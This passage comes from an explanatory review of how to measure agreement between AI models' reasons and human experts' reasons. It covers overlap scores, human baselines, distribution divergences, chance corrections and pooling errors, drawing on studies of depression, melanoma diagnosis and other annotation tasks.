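Coarse categories also make chance agreement more likely. If a person and a model each pick k categories at random from a list of n, their expected Dice score is k/n. With three picks each, that's 0.30 for a list of ten and 0.60 for a list of five. In practice, some reasons are given more often than others, so chance agreement is usually higher still. A researcher can estimate it by pairing each person's explanation with the model's explanation of a different patient and scoring those pairs.

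When researchers compare passages of text instead of categories, they have to decide what counts as a match. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) compares automatic rationales for ICD codes, the standard codes that hospitals assign to diagnoses, with rationales that people marked. One set of automatic rationales had an F1 score of 10.3% under the most favorable of four matching rules and 6.1% under the least favorable.

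People give different reasons for the same diagnosis, so a model's agreement score should be compared with a human baseline. To get one, the researcher asks several people to explain each case, then scores each pair of people the same way as each pairing of a person with the model. If two clinicians typically score 0.30, a model that scores 0.30 with them agrees with them as much as a colleague would.

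A model can beat the human baseline, though, just by always giving the most popular reason. Suppose that each clinician gives one reason for a case, and that 60% give low mood and 40% give poor sleep. Two clinicians picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a model that always gives low mood agrees with them 60% of the time. A score for a single case also can't show whether the model would vary its reasons as people do. Testing that requires comparing the full distribution of the model's reasons with the distribution of people's reasons.

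### Causes of distress in Reddit posts

CAMS was an early large-scale attempt to collect reasons for mental distress. Garg and colleagues assembled 5,051 Reddit posts, mostly from a forum about depression. Three trained students read each post, picked out the words that indicated a cause, and chose one of six categories: bias or abuse, jobs and careers, medication, relationships, alienation, or no reason. A clinical psychologist and a rehabilitation counselor checked their work. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two coders), was 0.61, just inside the "substantial" range.

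CAMS is a poor fit for measuring overlap because each post has only one category. One post describes neglect by the writer's parents since age 11, the loss of a girlfriend, alcoholism, and prejudice over the writer's weight. The annotators had to choose a "root cause" and put the post under relationships. A model that gave alcohol as the reason would score zero, even though the writer mentioned it.

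The categories also overlap. A post about being ignored by friends could fall under bias or relationships. Alienation, the largest category, covers feelings of meaninglessness and loneliness. In one example post, the writer feels that nothing is worth the effort. That sounds more like a symptom of depression than a cause, so the dataset partly mixes causes of depression with evidence of it.

Garg and colleagues' best classifier chose the right category for about 50% of the test posts, compared with 24% for always guessing alienation. Their classifiers were simple by today's standards, but they led to one of the earlier attempts in this area to compare a model's reasons with people's.

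In that follow-up, *Explainable Causal Analysis of Mental Health on Social Media Data*, Saxena, Garg and Ansari (2022) trained four small neural networks on CAMS and used two methods to find which words influenced each prediction. LIME makes many altered versions of a post, records the network's prediction for each, and fits a simple model whose weights show which words mattered. Integrated gradients moves step by step from a blank input to the real post and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each word along the way.

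The researchers then compared the top keywords with the phrases that the annotators had picked out. They represented each text by the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with related meanings close together, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two averages:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The average for each category ranged from 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the network and the method. Jobs and relationships scored highest, at 0.85 or above.

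Even posts in the "no reason" category scored between 0.72 and 0.79, although the annotators had found no cause in them for the network to match. So most of the scale from 0 to 1 is irrelevant here, and a score of 0.75 may only mean that both snippets are everyday English about someone feeling bad. The networks did worst on bias or abuse, with F1 scores of at most 0.30, yet the keywords for that category still had a similarity of around 0.8.

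Saxena and colleagues took their results as support for the annotators' interpretations. That conclusion is hard to accept without a human baseline, which they could have calculated by comparing one annotator's phrases with another's. Their second measure, word mover's distance, is more informative. It measures how far the words of one text would have to move to become the words of the other, and it did separate "no reason" posts (1.02 to 1.12) from the rest (0.82 to 0.93).

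CAMS is now used mainly as a source of data. *PRiME* (2025), for example, combines its posts with synthetic ones to test whether language models understand what people imply about their mental health. Later tasks for comparing reasons require several pieces of evidence instead of one cause. In a 2024 competition described in *Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), models were given a suicide risk level and had to find passages in Reddit posts that supported it. The organizers scored their choices against passages that experts had highlighted. This tested whether the models could find good evidence for someone else's judgment.

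Entrants in a 2026 competition had to give the judgment too. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (Li, Li and Gao, 2026) describes a system for this competition that assigns a risk level to a post, copies out the supporting phrases, and marks which of 24 risk or protective factors are present. Its phrases reached an F1 score of 0.76 against the human annotations. The matching rule was fairly lenient, since a phrase counted as correct if either it or the annotator's phrase contained the other and was no more than three times as long. Li and colleagues don't claim that the phrases caused the judgment, because the part of the system that judged the risk could read the whole post.

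Language models now seem to do well when they state reasons in words. *Large Language Models Perform on Par with Experts Identifying Mental Health Factors* (2024) reports this result for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on adolescents' Reddit posts. Reasons that researchers extract from inside a model tend to match people's much less well. In *WellDunn* (2024), the words that received the most attention in two language models had an overlap of 0.0 with experts' written explanations, though it's debatable whether attention explains a model's output. In the study of hospital codes, too, the rationales that language models wrote came closest to the human ones, while those extracted from the models that assigned the codes scored very low.

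### Dermatologists and a model for melanoma

Chanda and colleagues included the human baseline that the Reddit studies lacked. Their training data came from 14 dermatologists, who looked at 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi, chose the relevant signs from the list of 18, and marked where each one appeared. The dermatologists knew the correct diagnoses from biopsies. The model learned to predict the signs and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma signs, which makes it a concept bottleneck model.

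The researchers then recruited clinicians for a study in three phases, and 116 finished it. (Seven of them joined after the first phase.) Each clinician assessed the same 15 images every time, with at least two weeks between phases:

1. The clinicians diagnosed each image without any help, chose signs from the list, and marked the regions where they saw them.
2. They diagnosed the images again, this time with the model's diagnosis.
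3. They diagnosed them a third time, with the model's diagnosis, signs and regions.

The overlap scores use only the reasons from the first phase, so the clinicians couldn't have copied the model's. All of the scores are averages of Dice:

| Comparison | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Signs: clinician and model | 0.27 |
| Signs: clinician and model, both diagnosing melanoma | 0.46 |
| Signs: clinician and model, both diagnosing nevus | 0.23 |
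| Signs: two clinicians | 0.28 |
| Regions: clinician and model | 0.48 |
| Regions: clinician and an ordinary network | 0.39 |

Chanda and colleagues call this "strong alignment". The best support for this is that the model agreed with clinicians about as much as clinicians agreed with each other (0.27 and 0.28). If clinicians disagree this much, it would be unfair to expect the model to match all of them.

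But the clinicians' own agreement was low. If a clinician and the model each chose two signs, a score of 0.27 would mean that they shared about half a sign on average. The median Dice score was close to zero for both comparisons. Two short lists that share even one sign score well above zero, so at least half of the pairs probably had no sign in common. It would be more accurate to say that the model's reasons differed from a clinician's about as much as another clinician's did.

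Even this comparison may overstate how well the model matches clinicians. The clinician and the model gave the same diagnosis for 871 of the 1,089 assessments, and the overlap for these works out at about 0.33. For the other 218 it must have been close to zero, because the list has separate signs for melanoma and nevus. The figure for two clinicians also appears to include pairs who disagreed about the diagnosis. Such disagreements were probably more common between clinicians, because unaided clinicians had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on nevi) of only 66%, against 81% for the model. It would be fairer to compare the model with pairs of clinicians who agreed, but Chanda and colleagues don't report the overlap for those pairs. If two clinicians gave the same diagnosis 70% of the time, which is a guess, and shared almost no signs otherwise, their overlap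 when they agreed would be about 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the model.

The model had also learned its reasons from dermatologists, so some agreement was to be expected. A single annotator chose "melanoma simulator", one of the criteria for nevus, for most of the nevus images, so it became the model's most common reason for diagnosing nevus. Many of the clinicians in the study disagreed with that reason, which probably explains much of the difference between 0.46 for melanoma and 0.23 for nevus. When only a few people provide the training labels, a model can reproduce their reasons accurately and other experts may still reject them.

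The overlap of 0.48 for regions can't be compared with the 0.27 for signs, because two people who mark large areas of the same mole will overlap a good deal even if they have different signs in mind. The figure for regions also lacks a human baseline. Chanda and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary network trained without annotations. The difference shows that training on the dermatologists' regions helped, as expected, because the training directly rewarded the model for heat maps that overlapped with those regions.

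Clinicians trusted the model slightly more when its signs overlapped more with their own, as Chanda and colleagues had expected. In cases where the clinician and the model agreed on the diagnosis, the rank correlation between overlap and trust was 0.087, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.23 for melanoma and −0.1 for nevus, the latter perhaps because of the "melanoma simulator" problem. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with trust ratings from the second phase, when clinicians hadn't seen the model's signs, and found no significant correlation. Matching reasons may therefore have had a real effect on trust, but other things clearly mattered far more.

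### What eye tracking adds

In a follow-up, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) studied how dermatologists use such explanations. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, they tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists while each diagnosed 16 images, first with only a model's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. They counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point.

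Dermatologists made more eye fixations when they disagreed with the model. With only the diagnosis, they averaged 14.2 fixations when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With an explanation as well, they averaged 16.7 and 22.7. Both averages could have risen because the explanation gave them more to look at.

The dermatologists didn't list their own signs, so the study couldn't compare their reasons with the model's. It also can't show whether they look harder when a model reaches the same diagnosis for different reasons. That would be useful to know because a busy clinician is most likely to miss this kind of disagreement. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that eye tracking can't show why someone looked at something, and they suggest combining it with questionnaires or having dermatologists think aloud.

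The researchers' earlier model computed its diagnosis from the signs, while the new one has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs. This let it learn from images without annotated signs, and its balanced accuracy rose to 86.5%. But the signs no longer determine the diagnosis, so they could match a dermatologist's without reflecting how the model reached its diagnosis.

### The same verdict for different reasons

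The overlap between two judges' reasons is most revealing when they reach the same verdict, because comparing only the verdicts would show full agreement. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined such cases on a large scale. They compared the verdicts and reasons of three language models with those of clinicians. The task was to judge whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out anything a patient needed to know, rather than to make a diagnosis.

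In one example, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician and the model both judged the chatbot's answer incomplete. The clinician's reason was that it didn't warn her against weights that could fall on her abdomen. The model's reason was that it didn't say when to stop exercising and seek care, or mention conditions such as preeclampsia that make lifting unsafe. If a developer had used the model's feedback to improve the answer, it would still lack the clinician's warning.

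This was common. There were 8,725 pairs of judgments in which the model and the clinician both found an answer incomplete:

| How the reasons compared | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The model raised all or nearly all of the clinician's concerns | 24.6% |
| The model raised some of them | 45.2% |
| The model raised none of them | 30.2% |

When both judged an answer complete, their reasons matched in 49.4% of pairs and differed entirely in 49.3%. A mismatch means less here, because one of them may just have mentioned a minor gap that the other didn't.

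The 24.6% figure is generous in one respect, because DeLucia and colleagues measured only recall, meaning whether the model covered the clinician's concerns. If the clinician listed one omission and the model listed ten, including that one, the model would count as fully aligned, but its Dice score would be 2/11, or 0.18.

Other features of the study make the figure harder to interpret. GPT-5 Mini, a language model, decided whether the reasons matched and was also one of the three judges. The researchers gave it hand-labeled examples but don't report a kappa between its labels and a person's. For one of the two datasets, another model produced the "clinician" verdicts by checking the answers against criteria the clinicians had written.

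A bigger concern is that the models were bad at the task, with an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.66 for telling complete answers from incomplete ones. A model that guesses will often reach the same verdict as a clinician by luck, and then there's no reason to expect it to cite the same omission. Completeness may be especially hard for models to judge. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) had clinicians and language models rate answers about rare diseases. Their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.12 for completeness, compared with 0.34 to 0.39 for precision about timing. The proportion of shared reasons could be considerably higher for a diagnosis that models usually get right.

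DeLucia and colleagues also report no human baseline. Clinicians who choose from 18 signs for the same mole often pick none of the same ones, and an answer about pregnancy and exercise could leave out many more things. The models' 24.6% would be a serious failure if a second clinician named the first one's concern in 80% of cases, but close to normal if the second clinician did so in 30%.

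## Comparing distributions of reasons

One clinician's explanation is a poor standard for judging a model's, because another clinician would often give different reasons for the same diagnosis. If 40% of people blame the example patient's depression on the lost job and 30% blame heredity, no single answer can match them all. A researcher can instead give the same vignette to many people, run the model on it many times, and compare the two distributions of reasons, meaning the share of answers that fall into each category.

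Much of the best evidence comes from outside medicine, in studies of sentence comprehension, parliamentary speeches, emotions in text and research ideas. The methods carry over to diagnosis, but the results may not.

### Variation among people and among runs

People give different reasons even when they agree on the answer. *LITEX* (2025) studied this with natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Three people each explained the same answer to 1,002 items, and an annotator sorted their explanations into eight categories of reasoning. For 61.2% of the items, the explanations fell into more than one category. In one example, two people marked the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", as the key to the answer. One reasoned that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank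 top in Alaska.

A model's answers vary too. Language models usually choose each word at random, using calculated probabilities, so the same vignette can produce different answers. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), researchers ran a model repeatedly on 43 home-video clips. Its verdict changed between runs for 16% to 37% of the clips, depending on the setup. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) compared this variation with human disagreement on the task of extracting issues from court judgments. Two runs of the same model agreed less (an F1 score of 78.3%) than two human experts did (88.1%). A researcher who runs a model only once may therefore mistake a chance answer for the model's usual one.

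Some of the variation is only in the wording. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), one model gave three different diagnoses when a query was repeated, but all three belonged to the same clinical category. Researchers therefore need to code the answers into categories before comparing distributions, just as they do for a single case.

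### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Suppose that many people and many runs of a model answer the question "What was the main cause of this person's problems?" for the example patient. These shares are invented:

| Main cause | People (P) | Model (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life stress | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Heredity | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Childhood | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
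| Personality | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |

The simplest measure of the gap is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.30

This means that 30% of the model's answers would have to move to another category for the model's distribution to match people's. If someone draws an answer at random from an equal mix of human and model answers and sees only its category, they can guess its source correctly at most 65% of the time (0.5 + 0.30/2).

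Jensen-Shannon divergence is more common in research on language models. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is awkward to use directly because it is infinite if people ever give a reason that the model never gives. Here that happens with personality. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

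JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

For people, KL(P‖M) = 0.40 log₂(0.40/0.55) + 0.30 log₂(0.30/0.25) + 0.20 log₂(0.20/0.15) + 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.05) = 0.078. The same calculation for the model gives 0.121, and the divergence is the average of the two, about 0.10 bits. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no category in common. In the guessing game above, it is the average amount of information that an answer's category provides about its source, and 1 bit would be enough to identify the source with certainty.

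For small gaps, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the differences, so it can look low even when the total variation is substantial. A divergence of 0.10 therefore doesn't mean 90% agreement. Readers also need to know which version a study used, because natural logarithms would give 0.07 for this example, and some software returns the square root of the divergence, which would be 0.32.

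Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 if every answer is the same and reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of categories, if all categories are equally common. With four categories the maximum is 2 bits. In the example, people's entropy is 1.85 bits and the model's is 1.16. Dividing by the maximum gives normalized entropies of 0.92 and 0.58, so the model's answers are considerably more concentrated than people's. But entropy doesn't depend on which reasons are common. A model that named personality 40% of the time, childhood 30%, heredity 20% and life stress 10% would have the same entropy as people, but its total variation distance from them would be 0.40, which is larger than the original model's.

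None of these measures takes account of how similar the categories are. That is reasonable for causes such as heredity and life stress, which have no natural order, but it is a mistake for ratings. Suppose people all rate the importance of heredity as 4 out of 5, one model always rates it as 5, and another always rates it as 1. Both models have a divergence of 1 from people, although the first is much closer. Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, is appropriate for ratings because it multiplies each share of answers by how far it would have to move to match people's ratings. It is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second. Word mover's distance, which Saxena and colleagues used on Reddit posts, applies the same idea to words. To use Wasserstein distance for unordered causes, a researcher would have to decide how far heredity is from childhood, and the result would depend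 on that decision.

### Allowing for chance

Two groups of people drawn from the same population won't give exactly the same answers, so their divergence will be above zero by chance. With n independent answers on each side and k categories, the divergence expected from chance alone is approximately

(k − 1) / (4n ln 2)

With 20 answers on each side and four categories, this is about 0.05 bits, or half the divergence in the example. With 100 on each side, it falls to about 0.01.

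The G-test checks whether a gap is larger than chance would explain. It compares each observed count O with the count E that would be expected if people and the model had the same distribution:

G = 2 Σ O ln(O/E)

With 20 answers from each source, the counts are 8, 6, 4 and 2 for people and 14, 4, 2 and 0 for the model, and the expected counts for both are 11, 5, 3 and 1. This gives G = 5.5, which is below the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level with four categories and two sources (3 degrees of freedom). A gap this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. With the same shares but 100 answers from each source, G is 27.6, and a gap that large would arise by chance about five times in a million.

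So the same divergence can be convincing in one study and nearly meaningless in another. When both sides have n answers, G is 4n ln 2 times the divergence in bits, so a published figure is easy to check. The G-test is only approximate when expected counts are as low as 1, so a permutation test is safer with small samples. The researcher shuffles the labels "person" and "model" among the answers thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled divergence is at least as large as the real one.

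A non-significant result doesn't show that the distributions match. With 20 answers on each side, a researcher would often miss a gap as large as the one in the example. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) examined tests that compare models with human ratings and concluded that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make the tests more sensitive. Few medical studies could recruit 100 clinicians per vignette.

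### The pooling error

It is tempting to get around the shortage of answers by adding up the answers to many vignettes. This can hide complete disagreement. Take two patients and two possible causes:

| | Life stress | Heredity |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1: people | 100% | 0% |
| Patient 1: model | 0% | 100% |
| Patient 2: people | 0% | 100% |
| Patient 2: model | 100% | 0% |
| Both patients: people | 50% | 50% |
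| Both patients: model | 50% | 50% |

The pooled distributions are identical, so their divergence is 0. But the model and people disagree about both patients, and the divergence for each is 1.

Exam scores can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. In *Performance of large language models*, GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, took the same 335-question practice exam on radiation and cancer biology five times. Its total score stayed between 60% and 62%, but 21% to 33% of its answers changed from one attempt to the next.

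To avoid the error, researchers can calculate the divergence for each case separately and then average, but this adds noise. With five answers on each side of each case and four categories, chance alone would contribute roughly 0.2 bits. Averaging over more cases doesn't remove this, because the divergence is never negative and so chance always pushes it up. The average is hard to interpret without a baseline that has the same amount of noise.

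Pooled results are still useful because, sampling error aside, pooling can hide a gap between a model's reasons and people's but can't create one. The distance between two pooled distributions is never greater than the average distance for the individual cases. If a model's pooled reasons differ from people's by a total variation of 0.30, their reasons for individual cases differ by at least 0.30 on average.

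### Whose answers, and how many each

The worked example asks for a single main cause, but people often have several. In the Singapore survey by Tan and colleagues, the acceptance rates for the four kinds of cause of depression (99%, 64%, 62% and 29%) add up to 254%, so they aren't a distribution. Dividing each rate by 254% gives a distribution with shares of 0.39, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.11, but loses information, because a population half as likely to accept each cause would have the same shares. It is usually better to compare the acceptance rates one cause at a time, or to ask for the main cause as well. If researchers need a single distribution, they can give each person a total weight of one, split among their reasons, so that people who give more reasons don't count for more.

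The formulas for chance also assume that the answers are independent. They aren't if the same person explains several cases, because people favor certain kinds of reason. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the *LITEX* categories to explanations by people they could track from item to item. Among three annotators who explained largely the same items, one relied on general knowledge, such as social norms and typical causes, in 54% of explanations, and the other two in 16% and 20%.

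A standard correction treats n answers as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where m is the number of cases each person explains and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. A hundred explanations from 20 clinicians, five each, count as about 45 independent ones if the correlation is 0.3, and only 20 if each clinician gives the same reason every time. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar effect in one dataset, where the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across items. A permutation test can account for this correlation by keeping each person's answers together and shuffling whole respondents.

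Patients, the public and clinicians have different views on what causes depression, so how closely a model matches people's views also depends on which group it is compared with. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), a study of whether language models could safely replace therapists, compared the models' attitudes to mental illness with those of 1,171 Americans surveyed in 2018. GPT-4o showed less stigma toward depression than these respondents. But they were members of the general public, as the study notes, so the comparison can't show whether a therapist would have shown even less.

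Combining the groups doesn't solve this, because it repeats the pooling error, this time across the people giving reasons instead of the patients being diagnosed. If clinicians mostly name heredity and patients mostly name life stress, a model that splits its answers evenly between the two could match the combined sample perfectly but match neither group.

### Why repeated runs are not a sample of people

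A hundred runs of a model vary for different reasons than a hundred people's answers do, even though the two look alike in a spreadsheet. People's answers vary because people have seen, studied and lived through different things. The runs all come from one model and vary because each is drawn at random from the same set of probabilities.

How much the runs differ also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the draws are. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model chooses its main cause in a single step, and the shares in the worked example (0.70, 0.20, 0.10 and 0) came from a temperature of 1. At a temperature close to 0, it would always answer "life stress", and its total variation distance from people would be 0.60. At a temperature of 2, its shares would be 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 and 0, and the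 distance would be only 0.12. The distance would shrink without the model gaining any information about depression or people, and its answers would still never include personality.

Real models show a milder version of this. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four language models label the emotions in Reddit comments at four temperatures. For every model, the divergence from human labels fell as the temperature rose. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it fell from 0.55 at a temperature of 0 to 0.45 at 1. The researchers warn that sampling a model's answers in this way is conceptually different from human disagreement, and they use it only to estimate what the model itself tends to answer. Because temperature can affect the comparison, a study of reasons should report the temperature it used, and ideally the results at more than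 one.

Running a model more times gives a more precise estimate only of how that model behaves with that prompt. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, which concerns language models in medicine, separates repeatability (agreement under identical conditions) from reproducibility (agreement when conditions such as the user change). Repeated runs measure only repeatability. The choice of model also matters. In *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, explanations about HIV treatment were more alike within a family of models than between families. If a study has only 20 human respondents, running the model 10,000 times won't make up for the small human sample.

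Some researchers try to approximate a sample of people by telling a model to answer as different individuals. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, did this for a survey of computer security staff. They gave six language models the backgrounds of six real professionals, such as their roles and industries, and asked the models to answer as those people. The answers were consistent from run to run, but they varied less than the professionals' answers and tended toward the middle of the rating scales. A model's consistency across runs is therefore not evidence that it agrees with people. The size of these differences is uncertain because the sample included only six professionals.

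*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) suggests measuring how far simulated answers can stand in for real ones by calculating an effective human sample size, the number of real respondents that the model's answers to a survey are worth. If that number were 15 for questions about the causes of depression, a researcher could generate thousands of simulated answers and still learn only about as much as from asking 15 people.

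### A human baseline from the German parliament

A divergence is easiest to interpret when compared with the divergence between two groups of people. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually complete example. Trained students read passages about migrants and labeled each one as showing solidarity, anti-solidarity, a mixture or neither. Where applicable, they also labeled the grounds: shared belonging, need, what migrants contribute, or cultural difference. These grounds are much like reasons, but for a speaker's political position rather than a diagnosis.

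For each passage with at least three human labels, the researchers compared the distribution of those labels with the votes of three language models, and then averaged over the passages. They also split the students into two groups at random and compared the groups with each other. To see how bad the score could get, they shuffled the models' labels among the passages. The table shows the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence:

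| Comparison | Ten detailed labels | Four broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| People and other people | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Three models together and people | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| One model and people | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| Shuffled labels and people | 0.69 | 0.47 |

For the detailed labels, the three models together had a divergence of 0.39, which is 88% of the way from shuffled labels (0.69) to human agreement (0.35). For the broad labels, they got only 71% of the way, and their divergence was nearly twice the human one. Kostikova and colleagues conclude that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement. That conclusion fits the results for the detailed labels better than those for the broad ones.

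The detailed comparison probably also makes the models look better than they are. Only four or five students labeled the passages, so each half of a split contained two or three people. Two groups that small will often differ by chance, which inflates the human baseline. The models were compared with the full set of human labels, which is less noisy. With larger groups, the baseline would fall, and the gap between 0.35 and 0.39 would likely widen.

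The single models are also at a disadvantage because each gave one label per passage, so it could never match a passage on which people were divided. Part of the advantage of combining three models comes from having three votes, but the models weren't independent judges. When the combined vote was wrong, all three were wrong in 67% of cases. The combined models also tended to choose one side rather than label a passage as mixed. When most students had labeled a passage as mixed, another student agreed 42% of the time, compared with 31% for the combined models.

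The shuffled labels illustrate the pooling error with real data. Shuffling moves labels between passages without changing how many there are of each kind, so it left the pooled distribution of the models' labels, and its distance from the pooled human distribution, unchanged. The difference between 0.39 and 0.69 appeared only in the passage-by-passage comparison.

### Do models give a narrower range of reasons?

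In the worked example, the model's distribution of reasons had lower entropy than people's. Several studies have looked for this pattern, none of them in diagnosis, and their results are mixed.

*LITEX* tested how much of the range of human explanations a model covers. The researchers gave three models from 2024 the same items and answers as the human participants, and asked for several explanations of each. They placed all the explanations for an item on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and drew the smallest convex outline around the model's explanations. They counted the human explanations as fully covered if all three lay inside the outline.

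| Instructions to the model | Items fully covered | Items at least partly covered |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 1.7% to 4.0% | 15% to 22% |
| Explain it using the eight kinds of reasoning | 10.7% to 17.8% | 56% to 65% |

The figures in the top row are low, but people would do badly on this test too. Suppose that three more people explained each item. The triangle formed by their explanations would have to enclose all three of the original ones. There are 20 ways to split six points into a triangle and three other points, and the triangle encloses the other three in at most one of them. If both groups come from the same population, the new group would therefore fully cover the old one for at most 5% of items. *LITEX* doesn't report such a human baseline, so we can't conclude from its full-coverage figures that the models' range was narrower than that of three people.

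The difference between the rows is more informative. Showing the models a list of possible kinds of reasoning made them cover far more of the human range, so their narrow default range wasn't a fixed limit. But they didn't become much more selective. Even with the list, on average less than 6% of the area inside a model's outline overlapped with the area the human explanations spanned, so some of the improvement probably came from scattering explanations more widely. The map is also a rough guide, because t-SNE, the method that produced it, preserves which points are neighbors much better than distances and areas.

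Models can also justify too wide a range of answers. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) gave four models inference items with three possible answers and asked them to explain every answer they could reasonably justify. The models almost always explained all three, whereas four human experts together explained an average of 1.76 per item. Yet the models' explanations of an item were somewhat more similar in meaning than the experts' (average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.53 for the experts). Three of the four models repeated fewer three-word phrases than the experts did, so more varied wording does not mean more varied reasoning.

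Inoshita and colleagues' study of emotion labels found a large gap between language models' and people's labels, but the models' range of labels was not uniformly narrower. They built each model's distribution from 40 answers per Reddit comment, spread over 28 categories of emotion. The average divergence from human labels was between 0.45 and 0.59 for the four language models, and 0.30 for a much smaller model trained on the same kind of human labels. Only three to five people labeled each comment, so chance accounts for part of every one of these figures, but it can't explain the whole gap. On comments where all the annotators chose the same emotion, the language models' divergence was still 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the trained model. Three of the language models chose "disapproval" far too often.

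In that study, the narrowing was clearest in Qwen3-8B's ratings on a second dataset, in which people rated how pleasant, exciting and controlling a text felt. The model's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.34, about half that of people's ratings (0.48 to 0.68). This spread was the least like people's of the four models tested. Qwen3-8B still had the smallest average error, because ratings near the middle of a scale are rarely far wrong, so choosing a model by average error alone would have favored it.

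Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, report the strongest evidence of narrowing. They gave nine language models summaries of the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked for a new research idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted the published and generated ideas by the kind of opportunity they pursued, such as an unexplained result or a lack of evidence. The normalized entropy was 0.93 for the published ideas and between 0.55 and 0.76 for the models' ideas. Much of the difference came from ideas that connect separate lines of work, which made up 12% of the human ideas and 47% to 64% of the models'. The divergence between the human and model distributions ranged from 0.13 to 0.26 bits, of which chance would contribute only about 0.0002 with seven categories and this many ideas.

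Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the range further. When the researchers turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, its normalized entropy fell from 0.66 to 0.48, and 71% of its ideas were about connecting separate work. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changed in the same direction but by less.

This comparison pools the papers because each has only one human idea, so the true gap for a typical paper is probably larger than the pooled one. A more serious objection is that the human ideas came from thousands of research teams, while each set of generated ideas came from a single model. One researcher who wrote 11,683 proposals would surely repeat some favorite approaches too. Combining several models may not help much. When Chen and colleagues measured how similar the ideas for the same paper were, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were closer to each other (0.83) than either was to the human researchers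 (0.72 and 0.78).

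## What makes an explanation plausible, and to whom

Overlap scores and divergences measure whether a model gives the reasons people give. Researchers often call an explanation plausible when it matches people's reasons, but they also use the word for an explanation that people find convincing after reading it. Testing these two properties requires different experiments.

### Agreeing with readers and convincing them

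Published definitions tend to mix the two. Rizzo and colleagues quote two definitions from Jacovi and Goldberg. Under the first, a plausible explanation fits the user's understanding of how the model decides, and under the second, it makes the model's output convincing, whether or not the output is correct. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explainable AI, defines plausibility as alignment with human expectations. This includes both similarity to the reasons an expert would choose and agreement with what the user already knows, although a patient may not know the expert's reasons.

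Suppose a model explains the example patient's diagnosis by saying, "The weight loss points to depression, because people who are simply sad about losing a job usually go on eating normally." Few laypeople would come up with this reason themselves, but many might accept it because it is easy to follow and fits what most people know about sadness. Suppose 100 laypeople write down which facts show that this is depression before they read the model's explanation, and 6 of them mention the weight loss. If 80 of them then call the explanation a good reason, that 80% measures how persuasive it is, and its agreement with the reasons people gave is still 6%.

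An explanation can also match a reason people give and still seem implausible to them. For example, "This is depression, because the patient lost a job" matches a reason many laypeople would give, but on reading it, some of them might object that most people who lose a job don't become depressed.

People's ratings of an explanation can't measure whether it matches their own reasons, because reading it has already suggested its reasons to them. A reader can also accept several explanations that have no reasons in common. The ratings also partly reflect the quality of the prose and whether the diagnosis itself seems right. To measure both plausibility and agreement in the same people, a researcher therefore has to collect their reasons before showing them the explanation. It also helps to show some readers an equally well-written case for the wrong diagnosis. If they find it just as convincing,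 the ratings mainly reflect the writing.

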